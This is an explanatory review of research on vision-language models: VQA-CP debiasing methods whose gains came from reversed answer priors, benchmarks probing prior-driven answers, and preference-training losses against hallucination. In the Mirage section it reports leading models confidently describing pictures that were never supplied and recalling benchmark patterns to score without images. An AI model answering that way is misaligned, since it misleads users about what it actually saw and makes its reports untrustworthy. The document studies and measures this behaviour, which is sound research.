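On VQA-CP v2, it made no difference which regions the cues pointed to. The models trained on correct cues and those trained on incorrect cues were also either both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions, so they had probably improved for the same reason.

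Shrestha and colleagues thought the reason was that the extra loss disturbs what the network has learned, including the usual answers. In the training data of VQA-CP v2, "no" is more common than "yes", and in the test data it is the other way round. Any disturbance that weakens the habit of saying "no" therefore raises the test score. They checked this with a method that contains no information about images at all. It adds a second loss that trains the network to give every answer a score of zero, including the correct one:

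loss = L(scores, correct answer) + λ × L(scores, all zeros)

This method scored 48.9% when applied to only 1% of the training data, about the same as HINT and SCR. All the methods also lowered accuracy on the training data; HINT lowered it from 84.0% to 73.9%. A model that had learned to use images better should have kept its accuracy on that data.

The correct cues had some effect on attention. HINT's sensitivities matched human attention better with human cues than with random ones, but the correlation was only about 0.10. Just 30% of HINT's correct answers, and 20% of SCR's, depended most on one of the three regions that people found most relevant.

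*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) defends the idea behind these methods. It argues that researchers had trained and tested them on many questions for which the object detector had missed the relevant objects, so the models couldn't learn to attend to those objects. The cues were also imprecise. In GQA, a large dataset with questions generated from templates, matching objects by position marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but matching them by content marked only 2.6. More than half of the objects in the cues were therefore irrelevant. These flaws may explain why correct cues did no better than random ones, and better data might well change that. But better data would not support the original interpretation of the earlier gains, because random cues produced the same gains.

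### A test that rewarded reversed answers

The weakness that Shrestha and colleagues found in VQA-CP's yes/no questions also affects other types of question. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues show that, for many types, the answer frequencies in the test are roughly the inverse of those in training. A developer who knows this can score well without making better use of the images. They demonstrated this with methods designed to be useless in practice.

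One of them trains UpDn as usual, then at test time gives the model's second-highest-rated answer instead of its highest. Another, the random-image method, is closer to published work. It pairs each training question with the image from some other question and trains the network to give the original answer a low probability. Like CSS, this discourages the network from giving an answer without visual support. Unlike most earlier researchers, the team also set aside 8,000 questions from the training data, so they could test the same model on questions with the usual answers and on questions with the reversed ones.

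| Training on VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no, usual answers as in training | Yes/no, reversed | Other, usual answers as in training | Other, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UpDn | 79.5% | 43.0% | 55.7% | 44.0% |
| Top answer discarded | 44.1% | 82.4% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Random images, moderate weight | 70.7% | 75.1% | 53.4% | 46.0% |
| Random images, high weight | 64.2% | 83.9% | 50.5% | 44.2% |

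Discarding the top answer nearly doubled the score on reversed yes/no questions and nearly halved it on ordinary ones. The random-image method with a high weight scored 55.4% on the whole VQA-CP test, higher than any earlier method in the team's comparison. But on "other" questions it was no better than ordinary UpDn when the answers were reversed, and five points worse when they weren't.

Two habits in the field had concealed this. One was choosing a method's settings on the test itself, which many teams did because VQA-CP has no official validation set, the separate data developers normally use for this. Clark and colleagues did so for LMH and called it an important caveat. It matters a great deal here because the weight of a debiasing term controls how far the answers shift, and a team that tunes on the test can pick the shift that scores best.

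Developers also used a misleading test of how much their methods hurt performance on ordinary data. They trained a second copy of the model on VQA v2 and tested it there. In VQA v2, "yes" and "no" are about equally common for a given question, so a method that reverses training frequencies has little to reverse. With the high-weight random-image method, the retrained copy was only 2.7 points worse than ordinary UpDn on VQA v2, but the model that had achieved the high VQA-CP score was 10.5 points worse on the held-out questions.

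The published drops in score probably understate the damage for this reason, and they differ between papers. In Niu and colleagues' comparison, LMH lowers UpDn's score on VQA v2 by 7.1 points, to 56.4%. Wu and colleagues put the drop at 1.8 points. A model that weighed evidence properly would keep the prior for unclear images and lose little, so a large drop suggests that the training suppressed the prior altogether.

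Teney and colleagues found some signs of real improvement. On "other" questions alone, a method that trained on pairs of nearly identical examples with different answers gained 1.4 points on both the reversed test and the held-out questions. Another method gained 4.7 points on the reversed test but lost 0.8 on the held-out questions. These gains are harder to explain by reversed guessing, but they are a fraction of the headline gains of 10 to 20 points.

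### After the audits

No later work supports the earlier interpretation of the scores, and some of it repeats the same pattern. In *AdaVQA*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2021) raised three models' scores on the VQA-CP tests by about 15 points on average by changing only the loss. For each type of question, they counted how often each answer occurred in training and required the network to favour a rare correct answer by a larger margin than a common one. They computed the margins from these counts alone, without using any information about the images.

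Wu and colleagues' method reached 61.1% on VQA-CP v2 in 2022. It trains the network to give a question's correct answer a higher probability with the right image than with other images, some taken from real examples with the same type of question and others random. Without the random images, the score dropped to 42.6%, and without the real examples, only to 60.5%. Most of the gain came from the random images, and Teney and colleagues had used nearly the same technique to show how easily the test could mislead. The method also raised accuracy on "other" questions from 48.3% to 51.1%, and the copy trained on VQA v2 lost no accuracy there. It may have taught the network to use images slightly more, but this would account for only a small part of the 20-point gain.

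A fairer test keeps the original training data and doesn't reverse which answers are common. Two such tests appeared soon after the audits. GQA-OOD, by Corentin Kervadec and colleagues, sorts GQA's test questions by how rare the correct answer is among similar questions. A model that uses the image should do about as well on rare answers as on common ones. All the models they tested did worse on rare answers, and the debiasing methods did not solve the problem.

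VQA-CE came from a team that included Teney and three of the people who had developed RUBi, a leading debiasing method. They searched the training data of VQA v2 for simple rules that predict an answer from a few words of the question and a few objects in the image, such as answering "tennis" if the question mentions a sport and the image contains a racket. They then selected the test questions on which such rules fail. This test also covers priors that come from the image, which VQA-CP can't detect. Existing debiasing methods, including RUBi, were largely ineffective on it.

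In the 2022 reassessment by Agrawal and colleagues, the debiasing method CF-VQA lost fewer points between VQA v2 and VQA-CP than ViLBERT and ALBEF did, but this is poor evidence that it used images more. CF-VQA lost 10 points, while the various versions of ViLBERT and ALBEF lost 22 to 26. CF-VQA was not a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and had no pretraining on captioned images. The team concluded that building knowledge of the specific problem into a model helped more than a better architecture or more data, which is correct for VQA-CP scores. But CF-VQA's advantage over plain UpDn came almost entirely from yes/no questions, on which it was more than twice as accurate. On "other" questions, it scored 45.0% and UpDn 46.1%.

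These methods required a developer to know in advance which feature carried the prior, usually the opening words of the question, and their gains depended on the usual answers differing between training and test. Under those conditions, a change to the loss could raise accuracy on yes/no questions by 20 to 50 points. On questions that are hard to guess, the gains were between zero and five points, and several methods made the answers worse. The early methods therefore did not show even that a model makes fewer errors on cases like those in its training, since many of them added errors on ordinary questions. Any later method needs the same controls before a higher score can count as better use of the image: incorrect cues in place of correct ones, one model tested with both usual and unusual answers, and separate results for questions that are easy to guess.

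## Do current vision-language models still answer from priors?

The networks that researchers debiased between 2018 and 2022 chose from a fixed list of answers, and most of their priors came from one dataset. A current vision-language model writes its own answers and has learned from a large part of the internet, so it can have a prior about nearly anything people write about, such as the legs of a puma or the stripes on a shoe.

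In 2025, leading models still answered most questions about altered pictures of familiar things as if the pictures were unaltered. The leading models of late 2026 make few mistakes on easy questions about images, but the best evidence about these models comes from a test that was not designed to make the image conflict with the prior.

A model can get the same score for three reasons. Suppose it answers "2" for the three-legged peacock. It may have failed to detect the third leg in the image. It may also have detected the leg but have a strong prior that outweighs it. (None of the tests below measures log-odds, so "strong prior" here covers both an exaggerated prior and too little weight on the image.) Or it may be guessing from patterns in the benchmark, such as which answers usually go with questions of this kind. On most benchmarks such guesses are often right, so the score overstates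 the model's ability.

Each cause needs its own test. If the model can't make out the legs, enlarging them should help. Hiding the rest of the bird, or labelling it "peacock", changes the strength of the prior while the legs stay the same. Removing the image shows what the model would guess from the question alone.

### One question, three pictures

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao et al., 2025) introduced ViLP, a benchmark of 300 questions with three pictures each. One picture shows what the question leads people to expect, and the other two show something else. For example, the tall animal with the longest neck is a giraffe in one picture, a camel in another and an elephant in the third. Pictures like the last two don't exist, so the team made them with image generators, sometimes producing hundreds before one fitted. In the main version of the test, a sentence before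 each question states a fact that points to the usual answer.

The team wanted the usual answer to be very likely given the question alone and very unlikely once the model also has one of the unusual pictures. To check the first condition, they gave GPT-4o the questions without pictures. It scored 92.3% on the usual answers and 0% on the unusual ones, so guessing can't explain a good score on the unusual pictures. Avoiding the usual answer was enough on the yes/no questions of VQA-CP, but here a model that avoids "giraffe" must still name the right animal.

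With the pictures, GPT-4o scored 66.2% when the correct answer was unusual and 91.0% when it was usual. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 70.0% on the unusual answers, and people reached 98.3%. The images raised GPT-4o's score on the unusual answers from zero to about two thirds, so it was making considerable use of them.

Some of the lowest scores were due to the format of the answers, not to how the models used images or priors. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 1.7% because it often wrote a long analysis when the test required a single word. Cambrian-8B's score rose from 8.7% to 47.9% when the team accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

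Luo and colleagues also blurred and pixelated the pictures. Accuracy on the unusual answers dropped quickly, as it should when the evidence disappears. But GPT-4o's accuracy on the usual answers was only around 50%, compared with 92.3% without any picture. A model that weighed evidence would have returned to its prior and scored close to 92.3%, so GPT-4o may have given poor evidence too much weight on these items.

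All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. The team also proposed training models with corrupted images, a method that became one form of preference training.

### Familiar things with one detail changed

Earlier tests of this kind often put the prior into the question, for example by asking whether the mouse is smaller than the cat when the picture shows a giant mouse. The suggestive wording might therefore have caused a wrong answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) instead asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They changed one detail in each picture, such as giving a puma a fifth leg, adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo, or adding or removing a star on a flag.

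The model has to recognise the puma in the picture before it can recall from general knowledge how many legs pumas have, so asking this question without the picture would not reveal the prior.

The team tested five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.1%, and the best model, o4-mini, reached 20.3%. Average accuracy was 2.1% for animals, 6.1% for logos, 9.3% for flags and 26.3% for chess pieces. Overall, 75.7% of their answers were the usual ones. The team reports similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out later in 2025.

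The perfect score on unaltered pictures shows that the models had learned the usual numbers, but not that they could count. On the animal pictures, 94% of the wrong answers were the usual number of legs, but this doesn't settle what caused the errors. Every animal had exactly one extra leg, so a model that missed a leg would give the usual number even if it had no prior. And if a model can't detect the fifth leg, it should answer "four".

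Other parts of the study do more to separate the causes. In one, the team added the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas" on the four-striped logo. Accuracy fell by only two to six points, but poor visual perception can't explain the drop, because the stripes were as visible as before.

In another, they cut the objects out of the photographs and removed or changed the surroundings in the drawn images. Average accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%, so the surroundings had evidently been prompting the usual answer. Besides having a strong prior, the models were poor at counting. Accuracy rose by only 21 points while the share of usual answers fell by 41, so roughly half of the answers that no longer followed the prior were wrong in some other way.

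The study also tested optical illusions, and the results differed by model. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. The team drew versions in which the two circles really do differ, which reverses the correct answer. GPT-4.1 gave the well-known answer for 92% of the original illusions and 95% of the altered ones. Its answers hardly depended on the picture, so they were prior-driven in the strict sense. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the well-known answer for only 43% of the originals and 34% of the altered versions, so it was not following the prior, but its accuracy was not much better than chance.

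Telling the models to rely only on the image, or to check their answers, helped only slightly. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on some questions, but reasoning beyond that length was associated with lower accuracy. When o4-mini could crop and enlarge the pictures itself, it did so for only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by 1.9 points. Models trained specifically to count did better, averaging 36.0%. Vo and colleagues also found that the vision encoders pass on enough information to count legs with 95% accuracy, which suggests that many of the errors arise after the encoder.

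Counting seems to be unusually hard for these models. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL 32B, an open model, on about 400 pictures per task, about two thirds of them counterfactual. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 23.5% on counting, 72.9% on colours and 83.2% on shapes. A low score on altered animals therefore doesn't show that a model will do badly on all conflicts between image and prior.

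### Would a closer look help?

If models fail because they can't make out the relevant detail, showing them an enlarged view of it should help. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested this with PriVE-Bench, a set of 1,469 altered pictures with their originals. Some of the altered pictures show objects with a missing part or an unusual number of parts. Others show changed fashion logos or everyday objects with an unusual feature, such as a basketball in the wrong colour. The medical pictures are brain scans that combine a tumour from one type of MRI image with surrounding tissue from another.

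The researchers sorted the answers into three groups: correct, prior-following and other. A model that was merely confused should give many answers of the third kind. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave very few, about 2% each. Their accuracy was as follows:

| Type of question | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, altered | Claude Sonnet 4, original | Claude Sonnet 4, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parts | 97.1% | 57.7% | 88.8% | 62.3% |
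| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.1% | 19.5% |
| Fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| Everyday objects | 72.6% | 85.1% | 77.7% | 67.3% |
| Brain scans | 60.8% | 31.5% | 47.6% | 41.5% |
| Average | 78.3% | 46.7% | 70.7% | 46.6% |

About half of the drop in GPT-5's average comes from counting. GPT-5 did better on altered pictures of everyday objects than on the originals, so it doesn't follow its prior everywhere. The brain scan results are hard to interpret because both models did poorly even on the original scans.

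The team deliberately made the test hard by stating the usual fact in the prompt before asking the question and switching off extended reasoning where they could. The averages therefore show how these models did when the prompt stated the prior, which is harder than answering an ordinary question from a user.

The team then added two kinds of visual help. A crop shows only the relevant region, while a zoom panel shows the whole picture with an enlarged view of that region beside it. The zoom panel raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points and reduced its prior-following answers by 10.6 points. Since the rest of the picture stayed in view, some of its errors had probably come from not seeing the region clearly. GPT-5 gained the most from the crop, but only 4.5 points. Gains from a crop are also harder to interpret, because it removes the surroundings that may trigger the prior.

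The six open models gained almost nothing from either aid. Even with the better aid for each model, accuracy changed by between −5.7 and +0.5 points. For InternVL3.5-38B, the crop reduced prior-following answers by 2.8 points but increased "other" answers by 8.5 points, so a developer who measured only prior-following answers would have mistaken this for progress.

Enlargement was least useful for counting, where the zoom panel lowered the models' average accuracy by 3.1 points. Vo and colleagues likewise found that image resolution made little difference. If the models had only been unable to make out small details, enlargement and higher resolution should both have helped. The zoom panel also gave the models more help than they would usually have, because the researchers already knew where the relevant detail was. A model that chose its own crops would first have to suspect that something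 was unusual.

Showing the original and the altered picture together helped seven of the eight models. GPT-5 gained 7.8 points and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.7. But when the altered picture had a part missing, most models did worse with both pictures, perhaps because the complete object reinforced their prior about what is usually there.

### Answers about pictures that are not there

The most direct way to measure guessing is to remove the image. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models without any pictures. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described the missing picture in more than 60% of cases on average, when they should have pointed out that it was missing. Gemini 3 Pro reported the number on a Texas licence plate and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. Given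 the same question about a tissue sample, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Most of the models did this in 90% to 100% of cases when prompted to base their statements on the visual evidence. Researchers commonly include such instructions in tests because they improve accuracy when there is a picture. The models' consumer apps detected the missing picture more often, but adding a line saying there was one attachment largely removed this advantage.

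These results show that a detailed description doesn't prove a model used an image. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show the model would ignore an image if it had one.

The team next removed the images from six well-known benchmarks and divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. On average, the four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Some of this comes from lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them, a ratio of 67%. Random guessing would score 20%, which is already 31% of the model's score with images. But GPT-5.1's score without images was more than twice as high as chance, which shows that it could infer many answers from the text.

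The models rely partly on information specific to the benchmark. Adding a sentence that named the benchmark raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both of the medical and scientific tests where the team tried it. The name gives no information about any particular picture, so it must have helped the model recall the benchmark's questions or what its answers usually look like. The prompts behind the 70% to 80% figure also named the benchmark, so the figure includes this advantage.

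The team also trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. On the test questions, it beat every leading vision-language model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Like the question-only network of 2015, it succeeded using text alone.

Telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess is not an adequate control, because it underestimates how well the model can guess. When the researchers did this with GPT-5.1, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they compared than when they left out the image without comment. They think the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as if there were a picture. They may be right, but the instruction also asked the model to give reasons for its guess, which may have changed its answers in other ways.

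Their remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge, and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, which is about microscope images.

The filter behind the second drop keeps only questions that the models answered incorrectly without the image, so in effect it selects conflict items. The drop therefore isn't proof that GPT-5.1 can barely use microscope images. On questions with five options, a score of 15.4% is below chance, as one would expect if GPT-5.1 often kept its wrong first guess after it received the image. A model that only had trouble reading the images should score about 20%, unless it fell back on that guess.

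### The newest models on easy questions

ViLP, PriVE-Bench and the study by Vo and colleagues cover models from 2025 or earlier, and several generations have followed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models in November 2026. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and 316 of them include images. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered each question six times. The paper uses these attempts to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers.

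| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts | All 16 attempts, vision questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one attempt, even though the team had selected the questions because earlier models sometimes failed on them. Progress is also fast, as the two versions of Claude Fable show, so scores from 2025 are a poor guide to what the best models can now see.

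Most of the remaining mistakes are errors of visual perception, which made up 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models. The two largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths, at 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects, at 23%. More reasoning did little to prevent them. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its score for 16 correct answers rose by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks.

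In another 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed a changed detail, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different. These answers are prior-driven, although the changed detail was often in the text rather than in a picture. They made up fewer than 1% of all attempts, but most of the questions have no familiar version that could mislead a model, so this figure doesn't measure how often the newest models follow a prior when there is one.

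The labels behind the 73% and the 8% also describe what went wrong in an answer, not why, so the figures can't be read as the shares of errors caused by poor perception and by strong priors. An AI model assigned the labels by reading one failed response together with the question, the image and the correct answer. A second model agreed with it in 84% of cases, so the labels are fairly consistent. But if a model said that a five-legged dog had four legs, the mistake would probably be labeled a counting error whether the model had missed the fifth leg or had seen it and still answered from its prior. Over half of the counting errors in the benchmark were off by exactly one, which is also the difference between most altered animals and ordinary ones.

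The newest models' better visual perception should help them on conflict items, because some of the older errors came from poor counting and overlooked details, but it won't necessarily weaken their priors. To find out how often GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 still answers from priors, researchers would have to test them on altered pictures and on matched pictures that are equally hard to see but have no usual answer. For example, they could pair a five-legged dog with an invented five-legged creature. If a model counted the creature's legs correctly but not the dog's, poor perception would no longer be a good explanation for the error.

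## How does preference training penalise answers that the image does not support?

When a vision-language model describes a kitchen, it may correctly report a table but also report a sink that isn't there. Since 2023, developers have used preference training to reduce such *hallucinations*, which here means statements about an image that the image does not support. Each training example pairs two responses, and the model learns to favour the better one. Hallucinations include more than prior-driven answers. A model may report a sink because kitchens usually have one, or because it mistakes a grey box for a sink.

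### Where the pairs come from

The simplest kind of preference pair contains two answers to the same question about the same image, and the image supports one answer better than the other. Developers obtain the two answers in different ways.

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) collected answers to about 1,400 prompts from a model called Muffin and asked human annotators to rewrite only the false passages. The original became the rejected answer and the corrected version the chosen one. Answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

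The usual alternative is to ask people which of two answers is better. Yu and colleagues argue that this works badly for long descriptions, because each answer may get right what the other gets wrong. The two answers also differ in wording, and a model can learn to imitate the wording of the preferred ones. Corrections leave most of the words unchanged, and the team gave the corrected words extra weight in training. Afterwards, people found a false object in 21.9% of the model's answers, down from 33.6%. The corrections were probably not the only cause, because the team also trained the model on VQA v2, which reduced hallucinations on its own.

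Human corrections are expensive, so other developers used AI models instead. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2023) introduced HA-DPO, in which an AI model finds and corrects the errors in an answer. In *RLAIF-V* (2024), the model being trained writes both answers, and another model picks the one with fewer errors. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (2024) introduced POVID, which inserts errors into a correct answer to make the rejected one.

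Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, point out a weakness in each of three ways to build preference pairs. An inserted error may be one the model would never make, so learning to avoid it changes little. Correcting the model's answer may produce text that the model would never write. When the model writes both answers, they may share an error, which training on the pair does not penalise.

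### The loss

All these methods use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), the most common form of preference training, or a variant of it. DPO adjusts the model on the pairs directly, without first training a separate reward model to grade answers. For each answer, it compares the model in training with a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before the training:

gain(answer) = log P(answer | image, question) − log P_ref(answer | image, question)

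P is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer, and P_ref is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The gain is zero at the start and becomes positive if training makes the answer more probable. The loss for a pair is:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × [gain(chosen) − gain(rejected)])

The expression in the outer brackets is the *margin*. DPO treats σ of the margin, a number between 0 and 1, as the probability that the chosen answer is better. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when this probability is low. The scale β, often 0.1, determines how much a change in log-probability affects the margin. With a small β, the model can move further from the reference model before the loss levels off.

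Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the natural log of the chosen answer's probability by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer's by 3. The chosen answer becomes about seven times as probable as before, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The margin rises from 0 to 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, σ of the margin rises from 0.5 to 0.622, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474.

### The same change without the image

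A model can make this change without using the image. Suppose the chosen answer says a banana is green and the rejected one says it is yellow. The two changes together shift the log-odds between the answers by 5 towards green. The model could achieve this by reading the photograph better, or by adding 5 to the log-odds of "green" for every banana. The loss would be 0.474 in both cases.

The model from the banana example gives evidence only half its weight. Adding 5 to its log-odds for "green" changes its prior but leaves its evidence weight at one half. For a clear photograph of a green banana, the log-odds rise from −0.99 to +4.01, and the model now answers correctly. For an equally clear photograph of a yellow banana, they rise from −4.90 to +0.10, so the model now narrowly favours "green".

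Adding a second photograph for which "yellow" is correct would penalise this shortcut, as the balanced pairs in VQA v2 did. The preference pairs described so far each have only one image.

In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO needs the images. They trained Bunny, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, and trained another copy on the same pairs without the images. They compared the two on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 0 to 6. The copy trained without images scored about the same or slightly higher.

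Ordinary DPO had only raised Bunny's score from 2.11 to 2.28, so there wasn't much of a gain to explain. The experiment shows that a developer could get the same improvement on this benchmark from text alone, much as the question-only networks did on the early VQA datasets. It doesn't prove that the model trained with images ignored them.

### One answer and two images

The team's remedy, mDPO, adds a second kind of pair, in which the question and the chosen answer stay the same and the image changes:

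image loss = −log σ(β × [gain(chosen | true image) − gain(chosen | corrupted image)])

If training raises the chosen answer's log-probability without regard to the image, the gain is the same with the true image and the corrupted one. The gains cancel out, so the margin is zero and the loss stays at 0.693. To lower the loss, the model has to respond differently to the two images. For example, if the log-probability rises by 2 nats with the true image and falls by 1 with the corrupted one, the margin is 0.3 and the loss is 0.554.

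The corrupted image is a random crop of less than 20% of the original. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also tried unrelated images, which worked less well on Object HalBench, a test that checks which objects models mention when they describe photographs in detail. After training with crops, 27.0% of Bunny's descriptions contained an object that wasn't there, compared with 40.7% after training with unrelated images. The team attributes this to unrelated images being too easy to identify. A model can reject a beach as the source of a sentence about a kitchen without checking any detail.

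mDPO also addresses a weakness of DPO that has nothing to do with images. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two gains, so a model can lower it while making both answers less probable. If the chosen answer loses 1 nat and the rejected one loses 6, the margin is 0.5, the same as before. The team observed that the chosen answers often did become less probable, and added an *anchor* term:

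anchor loss = −log σ(β × gain(chosen | true image) − δ)

The threshold δ is normally zero. If the chosen answer gains 2 nats, this loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598, and if it loses 1 nat, the loss rises to 0.744.

mDPO adds the three losses together, so it discourages the text-only shortcut but does not rule it out. Take the change that raises the chosen answer by 2 nats and lowers the rejected one by 3, whatever the image shows. It reduces the DPO loss to 0.474 and the anchor loss to 0.598, and leaves the image loss at 0.693. The total still falls from 2.079 to 1.765.

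The image term greatly reduced Bunny's hallucinations. A false object appeared in 43.0% of Bunny's descriptions before training, 44.3% after ordinary DPO and 27.0% after mDPO. Removing only the image term from mDPO raised the figure to 40.3%, and removing only the anchor raised it to 34.3%. On MMHal-Bench, mDPO scored 2.96 and DPO 2.28. About half of that difference came from 12 questions with a false premise about the image, on which mDPO averaged 4.17 and DPO 1.50.

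### Comparing only images

Luo and colleagues, who built the ViLP benchmark of unusual pictures, went further and removed the comparison between answers. Their method, Image-DPO, compares a good and a bad image for the same question and answer. Their printed formula compares the ratios P/P_ref, whereas mDPO compares the logarithms of those ratios, but a change that ignores the image still cancels out. A model therefore can't lower any part of the loss by changing its answers based on the text alone.

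The model being trained helps make its own data. It receives a photograph from an existing collection and writes instructions for image generators and editing programs, which produce new pictures. It then writes questions and answers about these pictures. The team makes the bad versions by blurring or pixelating a picture or by editing its content.

For comparison, the team also trained models with "Text-DPO", which uses data from the same process but pairs a good and a bad answer to the same image. They repeated Text-DPO with corrupted images to check whether seeing such images is enough to improve models. All the results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 on which researchers have tested most of these methods. The questions are those from ViLP that come with a misleading fact.

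| Training | Unusual answer correct | Usual answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 71.3% |
| Text-DPO | 31.3% | 71.7% |
| Text-DPO, corrupted images | 31.0% | not reported |
| HA-DPO | 33.0% | 74.3% |
| Image-DPO | 34.2% | 75.0% |

Image-DPO improved both columns. This is encouraging, because a model that had only learned to avoid the usual answer would have lost accuracy in the second column. The corrupted images by themselves did not help. But the effect is small. On the 600 questions with unusual answers, Image-DPO got about 17 more right than Text-DPO and only about 7 more than HA-DPO, which compares answers rather than images. Without the misleading fact, Image-DPO raised accuracy on the unusual answers from 37.7% to 39.3%.

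Another model, Cambrian-8B, improved much more, from 8.7% to 20.8%. But many of its original errors were correct answers in the wrong format, so part of this gain may come from better formatting.

### Stronger and weaker evidence

mDPO and Image-DPO compare a good image with a bad one. Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, use three versions of each image, ordered by how clearly they show the relevant detail. Their method is called OPPO. The strongest version magnifies the regions to which the model pays most attention when it reads the question. The middle version is the original, and the weakest is the original with added noise. Two image terms then compare neighbouring versions:

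evidence loss = −log σ(β₁ × [gain(magnified) − gain(original)]) − log σ(β₂ × [gain(original) − gain(noisy)])

All the gains are for the same correct answer, so a change that ignores the image leaves both terms unchanged, as in mDPO. The answer also has to become more probable at each step through the three versions, so the model can't treat them alike. This is close to the idea of evidence weight, but the OPPO loss specifies only the direction of each step, while Bayes' rule also gives its size.

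To test whether the method depends on the model looking in the right place, the team shifted the attention maps at random, so that the strongest version magnified the wrong regions. On Object HalBench, LLaVA-NeXT, a later model in the LLaVA family, mentioned an object that was not in the image in 11.3% of its descriptions before training. The figure fell to 4.3% after OPPO and to 7.5% after OPPO with the shifted maps. About half of the improvement therefore did not depend on magnifying the right detail. This is still better evidence that the location of the cues matters than the earlier tests of HINT and SCR, in which wrong cues worked as well as correct ones.

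OPPO also includes the ordinary DPO loss and two further terms that compare the wording of the answers, so a model can still lower the total loss through text. Zou and colleagues measured how far training widened the gap in log-probability between accurate and hallucinated answers. The gap widened by 0.50 for OPPO and 0.44 for DPO with the image, and by 0.51 and 0.53 without it. The team regards OPPO's slightly smaller increase than DPO's without the image as a sign that OPPO relies less on text. But with both methods, the gap widened at least as much without the image as with it, so the models were probably learning, in large part, which answers sound accurate.

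*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses clearer and poorer images to produce the answers themselves. The model writes the chosen answer after seeing the original image and a crop of the relevant region, and the rejected answer after seeing the image with that region erased. The DPO loss then compares the two answers given the original image. The difference between them should reflect the detail in that region, though the model also receives a more helpful prompt when it writes the chosen answer.

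Since a model could still learn to distinguish these answers by their text, the team added a "calibration" loss. It compares the chosen answer's probability given the crop with its probability when the region is erased. The difference has to exceed a fixed value from the reference model. A text-only change affects both probabilities equally and leaves the loss unchanged. On AMBER, a test that checks descriptions of about 1,000 images against detailed labels, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 29.3% of its descriptions after the full training and in 33.1% without the calibration loss.

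The method also uses pairs meant to make the model less sensitive to noise. The model writes the rejected answer from a noisy image and the chosen answer from the clean one. It is then shown only the noisy image and trained to prefer the answer it gave for the clean one. This makes sense if the relevant detail is still visible through the noise, but otherwise it rewards an answer that the noisy image does not support. OPPO instead makes the same correct answer *less* probable when noise hides the evidence.

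### Answers that the model could have written

A good contrast does not help if the model can't learn from the chosen answer. Yang, Luo and colleagues explain why DPO has trouble with answers that are unlike the model's own. DPO is designed to make a model prefer better answers while staying close to the reference model. It penalises moving away using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes extremely large if the new model often gives an answer that the reference model almost never gives.

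Suppose a correction depends on one word that the reference model gives a probability of one in a million. Training raises the word's log-probability by 5 nats and lowers that of the rejected answer by 25. With β at 0.1, the margin is 3 and the loss is only 0.049. The strength of each update is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.047, so training has almost stopped even though the model would still use the word only about once in 6,700 attempts.

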